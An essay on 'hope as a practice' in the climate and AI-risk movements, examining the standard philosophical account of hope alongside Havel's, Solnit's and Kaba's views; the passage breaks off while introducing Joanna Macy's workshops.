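# Hope as a practice in climate and AI risk movements

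## What it means to call hope a practice

Hope as a practice is the idea that a person hopes by repeatedly choosing to act for what she values, whatever outcome she predicts. Activists who expect the worst use the idea to explain why they keep campaigning. It owes much to Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, who separated hope from prediction. It reached environmental campaigners largely through the American essayist Rebecca Solnit and through Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism who ran workshops on despair about the planet. Since 2022, people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will end human life have also debated it.

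Suppose a campaigner wants an international treaty that stops companies from building AI more capable than any human. She thinks the effort has a 5% chance of success, but she keeps calling legislators' offices. If a friend asks whether she has hope, what can she truthfully answer?

She is invented, but some real people resemble her. In October 2026 the reporter Ginnia Cheng profiled Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester, in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Rehman believes AI could bring about human extinction within two years. She has put her degree on hold and volunteers for Pause AI, a group that wants to halt the development of human-level general AI until effective regulation exists. She cries about the risk a few times a week, but she also hands out leaflets, gives talks and helped to organise an emergency protest, and she thinks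 there is still time to change course. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He put the risk of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item drawn from The Times, and his work is an attempt to change those trends.

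### The standard account

Most philosophers who write about hope start from the "standard account", even if they later reject it. On this account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and believe that it is possible. J. P. Day's 1969 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), requires only that the person wish for the outcome and give it "some degree of probability, however small". R. S. Downie had earlier specified, in 1963, that the outcome must not be certain.

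The definition is easier to handle with the notion of a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. A person hopes that *p* when she wants *p* and her credence in *p*, written c(*p*), satisfies

0 < c(*p*) < 1.

A person can hope that the treaty will pass only if she is uncertain whether it will. If she is certain it will pass, she has nothing left to hope for and can only wait. If she is certain it won't, she can only wish for it, as people wish they could fly. Almost every version of the account allows hope at any probability between these extremes. Some philosophers, including Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale, think an outcome must reach some level of probability before it is *rational* to hope for it, but a person can still have a hope that fails this test.

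So the campaigner can tell her friend yes. She wants the treaty, her credence is 0.05, and she hopes.

On the standard account, to hope for something is to want it and believe it is possible. Ariel Meirav objected in 2009 that two people can want something equally and think it equally likely, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Suppose two colleagues want a treaty equally and both give it a 5% chance, but one of them resigns and no longer reads the news. On the standard account, both of them hope. Philip Pettit and Cheshire Calhoun argue that a wish and a possibility alone cannot explain how hope drives people on when the odds are poor. Dentsoras (2026) adds that these conditions are loose enough to count plain expectation as hope. Philosophers have proposed further ingredients, from a resolve to act as if success were likely to a distinctive feeling.

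The gap matters in practice because wanting the treaty and holding a credence of 0.05 don't determine what an activist does or feels. Activists with that desire and credence might give the treaty sixty hours a week or an annual donation, and they might feel dread or calm. They might also make very different plans. Rehman has interrupted her degree. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, according to Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider story, in which he puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years above 50%. (This need not conflict with his 95%, since one figure has a deadline and the other is conditional.) Somebody else with the same credences might keep paying into a pension in case the world survives.

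One reply is that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify working toward an unlikely goal, without a special idea of hope. Suppose a campaigner's work raises the chance of a treaty from 4.9% to 5%. Her work is then worth 0.1% of the treaty's value. It would be worth the same if it raised the chance from 94.9% to 95%. Believing that success is unlikely is therefore not, by itself, a reason to stop.

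I think this is right about the low credence, but it does less than it seems to.

A campaigner who decides how much to work by how much difference she expects to make has to estimate her own effect, which is harder than estimating the outcome. That approach also doesn't help her in the third year, on a morning when she has lost every vote and would rather not get up. For mornings like that, advocates of hope as a practice propose that she decide what to do by asking what she values, and keep making that decision, so that neither a bad forecast nor a bad mood determines what she does. She still has to choose how many hours to work, but she consults her values when she does.

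### Credence, optimism, despair and wishful thinking

Arguments about hope go astray because several neighbouring words slide into one another. A credence is private. A forecast is a credence that someone states about a future event, ideally with a date, so that others can check it later. Optimism is the expectation that things will turn out well, which in numbers means a credence above 0.5 in the good outcome, and pessimism is the expectation that they will turn out badly. (People also use "optimist" for anyone more confident than her colleagues, and in a gloomy enough office a credence of 0.2 will earn the name.)

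Despair does not correspond to any particular probability. If Meirav is right, a despairing person may still want the outcome and accept that it could happen, but she has stopped treating it as something to aim for, and this is usually painful. Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true. The fault is in how the belief was formed, so wishful thinking can occur at any level of confidence.

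Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance that the treaty will be in force by 2036, and four people in the campaign's office have read all of that evidence.

- The campaigner holds 0.05, publishes 5% as her forecast and goes on working. She is a pessimist, and she hopes.
- The man at the next desk also holds 0.05 and wants the treaty as much as she does, but he has given up on it. He despairs.
- The treasurer held 0.05 until her daughter was born. She now holds 0.40, though no new evidence has come in. That is wishful thinking, and she is still a pessimist.
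- The director weighs the same evidence differently and holds 0.70. He is an optimist, quite possibly a mistaken one, but his wishes need not have moved him.

If the campaigner told donors 30% while believing 5%, none of these words would describe what she was doing. She would be giving donors a false forecast even though her own credence was sound.

### Hope for an outcome and hope as a stance

Gabriel Marcel, a French Catholic philosopher, distinguished hoping for a particular outcome, as in "I hope that the treaty passes", from simply "I hope". His own example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, is an invalid who risks despair if he hopes to be healthy by a certain time and that time passes. If he comes to see that not everything is lost without a cure, his hope no longer depends on recovering by then. Marcel described this second kind of hope as the act of overcoming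 the temptation to despair, and he based it on faith in God.

Secular activists can treat hope as something they do without accepting the theology, and this view has philosophical support. Sarah Stitzlein reads the American pragmatists Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey as treating hope as a set of habits. In this sense, a campaigner's hope is a stance towards her own conduct, which is largely up to her, unlike the outcome of treaty negotiations.

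The difference becomes clear when an outcome moves out of reach. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported a 2025 UN estimate that gave a 21% chance of keeping global warming below 1.5°C if countries met their pledges. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a temporary breach of that limit "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). On the standard account, anyone who hoped that warming would never pass 1.5°C now has only a wish, while someone whose hope was a stance looks for the next thing worth working for, such as a lower peak temperature.

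A sceptic will say that the campaigner has merely swapped one hoped-for outcome for another. This is partly right, since every campaign has a goal, and a stance with no outcome in view would be hard to tell from routine. But she was still ready to choose a goal and work for it after losing the first one, and advocates mean this readiness when they call hope a practice. A more serious worry is that no news could count against this kind of hope. Marcel thought this a merit, because a person who anticipates no particular event cannot be under an illusion about its chances. A critic would see it as a way to shield hope from evidence.

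People who share this view describe it in different terms. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) accepts a considerable risk of extinction and recommends "an active, optimistic stance" towards overcoming it. By the definitions above, this is a stance rather than optimism, because he does not ask readers to expect success. He avoids timelines and probabilities of doom in part of the essay because he considers prediction "the passive view of an outsider, not a protagonist", though he allows it a supporting role.

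### The two movements

The climate movement fears warming and the damage that later cooling would not repair. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to the UNEP report excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and each further fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible change in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral. To hold the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035; the newest national pledges, fully carried out, would cut them by 11–15%. UNEP also points out that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. Climate groups ask their members to march, lobby, strike from school, press banks and universities to sell their fossil fuel holdings, and burn less fuel themselves. Some ask them to risk arrest. Campaigners can measure success in fractions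 of a degree, so when they miss one target, they usually have another close by to work toward.

People in the AI risk movement fear that companies will build systems smarter than people and lose control of them, and that everyone will die or lose any say over the future. They often share their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) run from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. They differ partly because some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. At one demonstration pictured in Huck, protesters carried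 a spinning "Wheel of P(doom)" with segments marked "Everyone Dies" and "We're OK".

Some members of the AI risk movement do technical research on making AI safe. The rest are asked to do much the same things as climate activists. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, asks people who cannot switch careers to tell friends and colleagues candidly about their fears, post their views online, and write to, call and visit their elected representatives. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* asks the public to back restrictions on the capabilities that would make superintelligent AI possible. There is less time to act than in climate work. Vael Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, thinks the window for slowing AI down is probably short and measures the usefulness of new money in weeks. Extinction also leaves no fallback like limiting peak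 warming. People in the movement put their p(doom) on placards, so others will notice when someone answers a question about the odds by talking about hope.

Defenders of hope as a practice argue that it helps people face terrible odds and still do useful work. Critics argue that it lets people avoid stating the odds or asking whether the work is useful.

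## Václav Havel on hope without prediction, 1985 to 1993

In 1985 the Czech journalist Karel Hvížďala proposed a book-length interview to Václav Havel. Hvížďala lived in West Germany and Havel in Prague, and since neither could visit the other, they worked by underground mail. Havel first wrote out his answers, but both men found them too much like essays. Hvížďala then sent about fifty questions, and between Christmas and New Year Havel shut himself in a borrowed flat and recorded eleven hours of replies. He finished the final version in early June 1986. According to the Havel Center, the Czech title means *Long-Distance Interrogation*. Paul Wilson, who translated the book into English as *Disturbing the Peace* (1990), described how it was made when The New York Review of Books printed excerpts.

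Havel was nearly fifty and had little reason to expect that things would improve. The Soviet army had ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, and the government had banned his plays. At the start of 1977 he helped launch Charter 77, a declaration on human rights that 243 people initially signed. One of its three spokesmen, the philosopher Jan Patočka, died that March after a prolonged interrogation. Havel went to prison in May 1979 for almost four years, and there he welded gratings, cut metal and stripped insulation off cables. He uses prison as his example when he talks to Hvížďala about hope in hopeless situations.

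### The passage, claim by claim

Havel says hope is "a state of mind, not a state of the world". A campaigner who finds "hope" in opinion polls is using the word differently, because polls are facts about voters, and she can have or lack hope in Havel's sense whatever they show. In the longer text, which a blogger copied into a memorial post, *Václav Havel* (2011), he adds that hope is "not essentially dependent" on any estimate of the situation. Bad news can presumably still hurt, but it doesn't determine whether someone has hope.

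Havel also says that either we have hope within us or we don't. This makes hope sound like a gift or a temperament, which nobody can choose to have, so it is awkward to cite him in support of hope as a practice. A few lines later he calls hope an ability, which fits better, since people can exercise an ability and perhaps strengthen it. But he describes no method for doing so, and the idea that a person hopes by repeatedly choosing to is not his.

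Havel next claims that hope is not a prognosis. If he is right, showing that a campaigner will probably lose doesn't refute her hope, and her hope doesn't imply that she expects to win. Nor does it excuse her from making a forecast, though critics would later accuse people who talk this way of using hope to avoid saying whether they will win. On the standard account, hope cannot survive the certainty of failure, and Havel doesn't say whether his kind could. He does say that hope is deeper the more unpromising the situation in which people show it. Read charitably, this means that bad odds reveal how deep a hope is, because almost anyone can keep working while she is winning, though it can also sound like a recommendation of bad odds.

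Havel then calls hope "an ability to work for something because it is good". He distinguishes it from joy that things are going well and from willingness to invest in projects that will obviously succeed soon. By this definition, the colleague who resigned from the treaty campaign lacks hope, because he has the desire and the credence but not the ability. Havel still treats the chance of success as one reason among others, since he writes that one works for a thing because it is good and "not just" because it may succeed.

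Havel had already argued with a friend, the novelist Ludvík Vaculík, about how far such reasons go. Vaculík had suggested that people should either avoid acts that might land them in prison or consider what was worth that risk. In his open letter *Milý pane Ludvíku…*, Havel agreed that a man who plans to rob a supermarket should weigh the risk against the loot. But the state also jailed people for novels. It had jailed Jiří Gruša for one of his and left Vaculík free after one of his own, and it could as easily have done the reverse. A writer could not weigh the risk beforehand, because the police decided the punishment afterwards. This argument is narrower than the one about hope. It applies when nobody can work out the odds, while the passage in the interview also covers someone who knows the odds are terrible.

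In his most famous sentence, Havel contrasts optimism with hope, which he calls "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". In English, "makes sense" suggests a sensible plan, but the Czech noun is *smysl*, which Danaher and Williams (2023) translate in *Václav Havel's Meanings* as "meaning, sense, purpose". They give several translations of *Má to smysl*, the title of a collection of Havel's interviews, including "It matters". Havel is certain that the work is worth doing, and he can be certain of this even if he thinks it will probably fail.

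He gives an example elsewhere in the same book, which Reason's *Milan Kundera's Eternal Feud With Václav Havel* quotes at length. In 1972 he circulated a petition asking the Communist leader Gustáv Husák to include political prisoners in the traditional Christmas amnesty. Thirty-four intellectuals signed. The amnesty never came, so the petition failed in its stated aim. But when the prisoners eventually came home, they said the petition had given them great satisfaction and made their time in prison meaningful.

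Finally, Havel says that the deepest form of hope comes "from 'elsewhere'", by which he means that it doesn't come from favourable signs or the encouragement of a movement. He says its roots are "in the transcendental", although he admits that, unlike Christians, he can't say anything concrete about what that is.

### The sewer at Okrouhlice

By October 1993 Havel was president of the Czech Republic, and he used a shortened version of the passage in *Never Hope Against Hope* (Havel, 1993), an essay for Esquire. In the essay he recalls visiting artist friends in the countryside outside Prague in 1989. After a feast by a bonfire, he was leading a drunken friend down a dark path when he fell into a sewer. He tried to swim but sank deeper. People above flashed lights and held out arms, legs and clothing for him to grab. This went on for at least thirty minutes, until he could barely keep his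 nose above the surface and thought he was about to die. Then somebody thought of a long ladder. Two months later, by his account, he was in the president's office.

Havel says he was struck by how hope had emerged from hopelessness, but the story illustrates his idea poorly. He predicted that he would drown, and he was wrong because other people rescued him. That is a reason to distrust one's own gloomiest forecasts, but it doesn't illustrate working for a good cause when the forecast is right.

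*Disturbing the Peace* contains a more serious argument for the same distrust. Havel recalls that Czechoslovak society was apathetic in 1967 but stood up to a foreign army a year later. In Liberec, where he was staying during the invasion, a gang of local toughs took down every street sign overnight so that the soldiers would get lost. Barely a year later, the same society had sunk into a demoralisation worse than the first. He concluded that nobody should be confident about what to expect of it. This supports wide uncertainty in both directions, since the relapse surprised him as much as the resistance had.

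In the essay, Havel now says that each person must find hope within himself and can't delegate the job, which brings him a little closer to the idea of hope as a practice. A copy on a University of Notre Dame website describes hope as "an ability to work for something to succeed". It omits the words about doing it because it is good, as well as the line about "elsewhere". The first omission may be an editor's or a typist's slip, but it removes the contrast that the original sentence depends on.

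### Certainty and its grounds

A sceptic can object that Havel gives up the belief that things will go well but keeps the belief that the work is worth doing, and a person can be wrong about that too. The men who interrogated Patočka may have been certain that their work made sense. Havel himself warned, in a passage Ericson quotes in *That Old-Time Religion*, that fanatics can transfer their faith from one doctrine to another overnight without losing intensity.

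The best reply is that this belief does have grounds, though they differ from the grounds for a forecast. When the state arrested members of the Plastic People of the Universe, an underground rock band, in 1976, Havel gave two reasons for defending them. Somebody ought to act when people are unjustly arrested, and if these arrests passed unnoticed, the government might start locking up anyone who thought independently. An opponent could dispute either reason without predicting whether the campaign would succeed. But this reply requires dropping the word "certainty", because people revise their judgements about what is good. A campaigner can still act on a firm judgement while admitting that she might one day change it.

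The novelist Milan Kundera had raised a harder problem in 1969, in a dispute with Havel over what had survived the Soviet invasion. He said that Havel saw no surviving hopes and yet called for risky action. According to the translation in RFE/RL's *The Debate That Won't Die*, Kundera argued that such action could only expose the world's amorality and "display its author in all his pure morality", which he called moral exhibitionism. He also suspected that this motive distorts the forecast, since someone who wants to display himself will prefer to believe that the situation is hopeless, because then he need not think about tactics. Kundera returned to the subject in his 1984 novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being*, in which a surgeon declines to sign a petition for political prisoners because he thinks it won't free them and will bring more police to frighten his wife.

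Havel's record shows that he and his allies considered the consequences of their tactics. He and the philosopher Jiří Němec planned the campaign for the Plastic People in stages, beginning with modest steps so that the government could retreat with dignity. More than seventy people eventually signed a petition. The authorities released many of the defendants and, apart from a smaller trial in Pilsen, sent only four to prison. Later, the organisers of Charter 77 tried to talk some friends out of signing it because they thought those friends' work was too valuable to endanger.

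But Havel concedes part of Kundera's point when he defends the 1972 petition by its results. The prisoners took comfort, and other citizens began to recover their nerve, which Havel saw as a forerunner of Charter 77. He had argued similarly in a letter to Alexander Dubček, the leader of the 1968 reforms. Gershman, in *Michnik's Homage to Havel*, quotes him as saying that "a purely moral act" with no hope of immediate political effect can gradually acquire one. So "regardless of how it turns out" can hardly mean regardless of every consequence. It is easier to defend if it means regardless of whether the act achieves its stated aim. Even then, the surgeon's worry about his wife still applies, since a protester's family may suffer for an act that makes sense only to him.

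### Hope from "elsewhere" without religion

Havel was not a conventional believer. When Hvížďala asked him about a rumour that he had converted to Catholicism, he said he had not. Ericson recounts that Havel did not pray and that he attended secret masses in prison without taking Communion. Havel called himself a believer only in the sense that he thought neither life nor the universe is just "in and of itself", and that nothing disappears forever. He kept to this view as president, and in a speech in Washington in April 1993 he spoke of the universe's "metaphysical order, which is the source of the moral order".

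The American philosopher Richard Rorty admired the way Havel and Patočka defended civil rights but criticised the philosophy they attached to their politics, which he thought could do without it, according to Mori (2022) in *Pursuit of Happiness e speranza post-moderna*. A secular reader can partly agree with Rorty. Breyfogle, in *Hope, Vaclav Havel*, reads Havel's "elsewhere" as a wider perspective and the goodness of the cause. On that reading, a campaigner draws on values she held before the bad news arrived and that the news has not changed. Havel allows that a convinced atheist may have more of this hope than ten metaphysicians together, though he adds that the atheist would not share his view that its roots are transcendental.

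In September 1981 Havel wrote to his wife from a prison hospital bed that people need to feel their lives are "known about" and valued somewhere, even "from 'the cosmic point of view'". If they are, no honest effort is ever wasted. A secular reader loses that assurance, and a failed effort then matters only to the people it affected and those who remember it. In 1972 the prisoners could remember, but nobody would be left to remember a campaign that failed to prevent human extinction, so its members would have to find their reasons in what the work was worth while they were doing it.

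### The passage after the revolution

Communist rule in Czechoslovakia collapsed in late 1989, and Havel became president that December. The English translation came out the following spring. In *Václav Havel* (1993), the critic Robert Skloot was already writing of a "Havel industry". Most English-speaking readers have therefore read these words knowing that Havel won. If the regime had lasted another thirty years, few of them would have read the words at all, and people seldom quote the dissidents who died before it fell. An obituary post on the blog Speculum Criticum, also called *Václav Havel* (2011), points out that the revolution made no difference to people such as Patočka who did not live to see it.

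One version of this complaint doesn't fit the dates. Havel finished the book three and a half years before the revolution and described his country's conditions as seemingly hopeless, so he was not describing a victory in hindsight. The blog post also replies that Havel knew his success proved nothing about hope. This is logically correct, because if hope of this kind does not depend on results, it can't be confirmed by the revolution or discredited by Patočka's death. Readers are wrong to treat Havel's life as evidence that people who persist against the odds tend to win, because they have chosen their example from among the winners.

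Havel's claim that this hope is "the only one that can keep us above water" does need evidence about people. Dissidents who had this hope and broke down anyway have left few quotations, so we can't judge from the famous cases how reliably it works. His own case is mixed. After his first imprisonment in 1977 he felt "boundless despair", partly because he had told his interrogator that he meant to resign as a Charter spokesman and the authorities used this to disgrace him. When the police came for him again in 1979, he was calm. After his release he kept writing plays and essays, but he told Hvížďala that he took less spontaneous delight in things and needed more dogged determination to finish his work. His wife thought prison had hardened him.

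## Rebecca Solnit and Mariame Kaba on hope in activism, 2003 to 2026

Rebecca Solnit began writing about hope just after the antiwar movement she supported failed to stop the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By her estimate, 10 to 30 million people on seven continents had marched against it on one weekend that February. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and by mid-May the war looked almost over. Solnit then sent an unsolicited essay, "Acts of Hope", to TomDispatch, a political website whose editor, Tom Engelhardt, thought the movement had gone home in despair. He posted it on 19 May. Readers emailed it to one another, alternative weeklies reprinted it without permission, and one activist handed it out as a brochure. Solnit expanded it into a book, *Hope in the Dark*, and wrote a new foreword for the 2016 edition.

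Solnit's essay opens with a line from Virginia Woolf's journal for January 1915, in which Woolf wrote that the future is dark, which is "the best thing the future can be". Solnit takes "dark" to mean inscrutable rather than terrible. But the future Woolf faced was both inscrutable and terrible, since most of the soldiers who would die in the First World War were still alive when she wrote that line.

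### The argument from uncertainty

Solnit starts from the claim that nobody knows what will happen. She asks who, twenty years earlier, would have imagined that the Soviet Union would be gone or that the imprisoned Nelson Mandela would become president of South Africa. She says that people who despair presume to know what comes next.

In *A Hopeful Manifesto for the Defeated Activist*, an excerpt from the 2016 foreword, Solnit argues that optimists and pessimists make the same mistake. Optimists think all will be fine without our involvement, pessimists think the opposite, and "both excuse themselves from acting". She uses both words for people who feel certain of the outcome, so her criticism applies to people who are certain or behave as if they were. It doesn't apply to a pessimist who still works every day campaigning for a treaty.

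Solnit then argues that acts have late and indirect effects. A member of Women Strike for Peace, an early American antinuclear group, felt foolish protesting in the rain outside Kennedy's White House. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, by then one of the most prominent antinuclear campaigners, say that seeing a small group of women standing there in the rain had changed his mind. Nobody could have counted this as a result on the day of the protest. Solnit therefore compares history to weather rather than to checkers, because a game of checkers ends and the players can add up the score.

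Solnit concludes that it makes sense to act, since "in the spaciousness of uncertainty is room to act". A campaigner who quits because she thinks she is losing can't know whether she is right.

### From Nevada to Kazakhstan

In the late 1980s Solnit was one of thousands who protested to close the Nevada Test Site, where the United States and Britain have exploded more than a thousand nuclear bombs. The protesters failed to close it. On 27 February 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov was supposed to read poetry on live television, but instead he read a manifesto demanding that the Soviet Union close its test site at Semipalatinsk, and he called a meeting. Five thousand people came to the Writers' Union the next day. They called themselves the Nevada-Semipalatinsk Antinuclear Movement, and the Soviet site closed in 1991.

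The name is good evidence that the Kazakhs knew about the American protests and were encouraged by them. It doesn't show that their movement wouldn't have formed without those protests. They had their own reasons to object to nuclear explosions in their country, and the Soviet state was falling apart by the time the site closed. Solnit herself calls Suleimenov the catalyst and says he had a platform because his country loved poets. The Nevada protesters probably contributed something, though nobody can say how much, and none of them could have planned it. That is enough for Solnit's purpose, because anyone who had assessed the results when the protesters went home would have missed this one.

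Some of Solnit's other examples of victory are weaker. She suggests that the marches of 2003 persuaded the Bush administration not to carry out saturation bombing of Baghdad, but she gives no evidence and admits that "we will likely never know". She also describes a picket on 7 April 2003 at the port of Oakland, outside a company shipping arms to Iraq. Police fired wooden bullets and beanbags, injuring fifty activists, nine dockworkers and three members of the media. "Told that way, violence won," she writes. But the shooting pushed the dockworkers into a closer alliance with the protesters, and when the picket returned on 12 May, the shipping companies cancelled the work shift. The alliance was a real gain, but a writer who can choose where to end the story will find some gain in almost any defeat.

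### Unknown and open

The argument is most vulnerable where Solnit moves from "nobody knows" to "there is room to act". An outcome is unknown to a campaigner as long as her credence in it is neither 0 nor 1. For the outcome to be open in the sense an activist needs, her side's chance of winning, *p*, must be higher with the campaign than without it:

*p*(win, with campaign) > *p*(win, without campaign).

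An outcome can be unknown without being open to change. If a friend tosses a coin and covers it with her hand, neither of you knows how it landed, and nothing you do will change that. An outcome can also be open and still look bad. If a campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 5%, it makes success five times as likely but still has a 95% chance of failing.

Solnit uses history to argue that campaigns change outcomes. Her examples show that they sometimes have, but can't show how often, because a list of victories leaves out the defeats. If fifty of a thousand long-shot campaigns succeeded, a writer could fill a book with true stories of persistence rewarded, and readers might never guess that the other 950 failed. The same problem affects her witnesses. A Cambodian night-school student told Solnit that without hope she would not have struggled, and without struggle she would not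 have survived the Khmer Rouge. She may be right about herself, but Solnit could not hear from people who also hoped and struggled but were killed.

Solnit's comparison with weather, in which a butterfly's wingbeat changes the weather on another continent, also weakens her argument. If small acts can have huge effects that nobody foresees, some of those effects will be bad, and a leaflet might set off a backlash as easily as a movement. Unpredictability alone doesn't justify handing out the leaflet. A campaigner also needs some evidence that campaigning tends to push events the right way, and a campaigner who has that evidence can predict the future a little better than Solnit says.

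Solnit has several answers. She has never denied that odds exist, and she wrote in the 2003 essay that there are "probabilities and likelihoods" but no guarantees. In *From Despair to Possibility*, a 2023 interview with the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, she recalls that forecasters gave Hillary Clinton about an 87% chance of winning the 2016 election and that many people treated this as 100%. But "we live in the 13% chance about 13% of the time", she says. This is a good answer to people who round 95% up to certainty, but a much weaker one to people who take the 95% at face value, because the 5% outcome happens only about 5% of the time. Solnit also dreaded the unlikely result in her example.

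She also says that people can change the odds. Campaigners fought the Keystone XL oil pipeline for about a decade, and others told them they would lose "all the way until we won". This is a fair reply to a forecaster who has assumed that nobody will resist. But a careful forecaster has already allowed for the likely resistance, so the treaty campaigner would be counting her own efforts twice if she raised the 5% because of them.

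Solnit acknowledges that major movements have failed. In a tenth-anniversary essay published by Guernica, she warned that people can lose the rights they have won. The victories she cites are best understood as counterexamples to the claim that small groups never beat powerful interests. A single case refutes that claim, and Solnit has dozens, but they can't also be used as a sample to estimate the next campaign's chances.

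At one point in the interview, Solnit stops arguing from uncertainty and says the greatest activists don't ask whether a thing looks likely; they say it is right and do it. This is Havel's argument, and she quotes his best-known sentence in support. In her version, hope is the certainty that something is "worth doing" however it turns out. The published translation has "makes sense", though her wording is close to the Czech. Her argument from uncertainty no longer applies once defeat is certain, but Havel's reason for acting, that the work is good, might still hold.

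### *Not Too Late* and after

In 2020 Solnit met Thelma Young Lutunatabua, a climate activist based in Fiji. They thought better facts, and better ways of understanding them, could ease much of the despair they saw. In 2022 they started a website called Not Too Late, and a book of the same name followed in April 2023. DeSmog's *Hope Amid Climate Chaos* (2023) connects the project to Solnit's older idea of hope as a sense that there might be a door out of present troubles, even before anyone has found it.

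The new project depended more on evidence. Solnit and Lutunatabua recruited four or five leading climate scientists, along with organisers and people from places already suffering the effects of climate change. They did so because they had met people who believed, without checking, that it was too late and that nobody was doing anything. Solnit tells such people to respect despair as an emotion but not to mistake it for an analysis. Her position here is easier to test than the statement that the future is dark, which nobody can refute. "Not too late" could turn out to be false, depending on what it is not too late for. It may be too late to avoid passing 1.5°C of warming but not too late to lower the peak.

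Time also matters more in climate activism. Solnit likes to tell the story of a dozen men in London who set out to abolish slavery in the British Empire. Only one of them lived to see it happen, fifty years later. American women waited about eighty years for the vote. These are good examples for people who expect quick results. But Solnit calls the 2020s "the decade of decision" for the climate, and a victory eighty years from now would come after much of the damage it was meant to prevent.

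Deadlines can mislead activists too. Inside Climate News' *From the Frontlines of the Climate Movement, A Message of Hope*, an article about the anthology, begins with twenty-year-old Abby Leedy, who confronted Senator Joe Manchin from a wheelchair in October 2021, on the seventh day of a hunger strike. She told him that unless the country passed massive climate action that fall, "it is too late". Congress passed nothing of that scale that fall. The following August it passed a smaller climate package with Manchin's vote, and in 2025 it cut much of that package back. It would have been too early to give up when Leedy's deadline passed, and Solnit had warned against going home after a win like the August vote.

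In *The Beginning Comes After the End* (2026), Solnit looks back at how far ideas about race, gender and nature have shifted within her lifetime. The 2003 essay has a passage on the same theme, but it puts more emphasis on how little anyone knows about the future. The book's argument is easier to defend because readers can check the past, but it is less help to a climate campaigner who wants to know whether change will come in time.

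### "Hope is a discipline"

Mariame Kaba is an American organiser who works to abolish prisons and policing. An early record of her best-known phrase, "hope is a discipline", is a Beyond Prisons podcast interview, *Hope Is A Discipline feat. Mariame Kaba*, apparently from late 2017. One of the hosts thanks her for a recent Twitter post about the idea. Kaba says she got the phrase from someone else, a nun she had heard speak many years earlier about lifelong commitment to social justice. She told The Intercept in 2021 that she couldn't remember the nun's name. As Kaba recalls it, the nun thought that living as if one were already in the afterlife was a form of escape, and she wanted people to practise hope every day in this world.

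Much of the podcast concerns Bresha Meadows, a girl in Ohio who killed her father in July 2016, at fourteen, after he had abused the family for years. If prosecutors had tried her as an adult, she would have faced 25 years to life. Kaba and her allies publicised the case and helped the family with its costs, which included almost $20,000 for a month of psychiatric evaluation. The prosecutors agreed to keep the case in the juvenile system, which Kaba calls a "mini-victory". Meadows then accepted a plea deal for a few more months in detention and six months in a mental health facility. Kaba considers forced treatment another kind of jail, but she supported the girl's decision. Abolitionists often get results like this, which are much better than the alternative but fall far short of what they believe in.

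Kaba told The Intercept that discipline is less about how she feels than about "making a decision every day" to get up and go on struggling. Solnit's argument from uncertainty lacks this daily decision, so a person can accept every step of it and still not act. Kaba treats hope as a repeated practice that doesn't depend on a good argument or a good mood. She also narrows the daily choice by asking only what the next best thing to do is, not the seventeen after it.

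Kaba also relies less on victories than Solnit does. Her father took part in Guinea's independence struggle and was deeply disillusioned by what followed, and she says she is "not a progress-narrative person". If her work helps one or two people, that is enough for her. She tells young organisers that movements do not happen on their personal timeline.

In *Read This If You're New and Trying to Find Your Way*, a letter to young activists, Kaba rejects the idea that hope is a disposition people either have or don't. Havel had made a very similar point. Kaba writes that she can't control social forces but can choose what she does each day. She credits Joanna Macy with the idea that a person can hope without optimism, even while grieving.

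On the podcast, Kaba had separated hope from prediction less clearly. She said that hope is not optimism, but she also said she believed "ultimately that we're going to win", because more people want justice than oppose it. That is optimism by the definition used here. She also approved of the evangelical writer Jim Wallis's saying that hope means "believing in spite of the evidence and watching the evidence change". A campaigner who became more confident of winning on those grounds would be thinking wishfully. In the letter, Kaba writes that she doesn't know how things will turn out and is not an optimist. This later version is easier to defend because the discipline applies only to what she does, not to what she predicts.

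Solnit helped bring Kaba's phrase into climate work. She quoted it in the Tricycle interview about *Not Too Late* and explained it as a commitment to "who you want to be", which means trying without being confident of the outcome. Kaba had already listed environmental health among the aims of abolition, so the borrowing was fairly natural. But her test of success is harder to apply to the climate. Kaba could see whether Bresha Meadows was better off, while someone who lobbies for lower emissions will seldom meet anyone their work has saved. Without such feedback, a disciplined activist might spend years on a tactic that doesn't work. Kaba does tell organisers to experiment, study together and learn from their mistakes, and climate campaigners need that advice at least as much as the slogan.

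She tells friends who reject hope that they may give it up as long as they keep trying. But in the same letter she calls action "a practice of hope", so by her own account the friends who keep trying haven't given up hope.

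## Joanna Macy's workshops and the three steps of Active Hope

In the spring of 1977 Joanna Macy went to a day-long symposium on threats to human survival. She had campaigned for social causes all her life, and nothing she heard was new to her. But the day ended with a film about baby seals, and on the train home across the Charles River in Boston she began to weep. For weeks, she says in *Joanna Macey interviewed by John Rowan* (1983), she wondered how anyone could live with such knowledge without going numb or mad. When she raised the question with other people, they tried to cheer her up or asked how things were with her husband.

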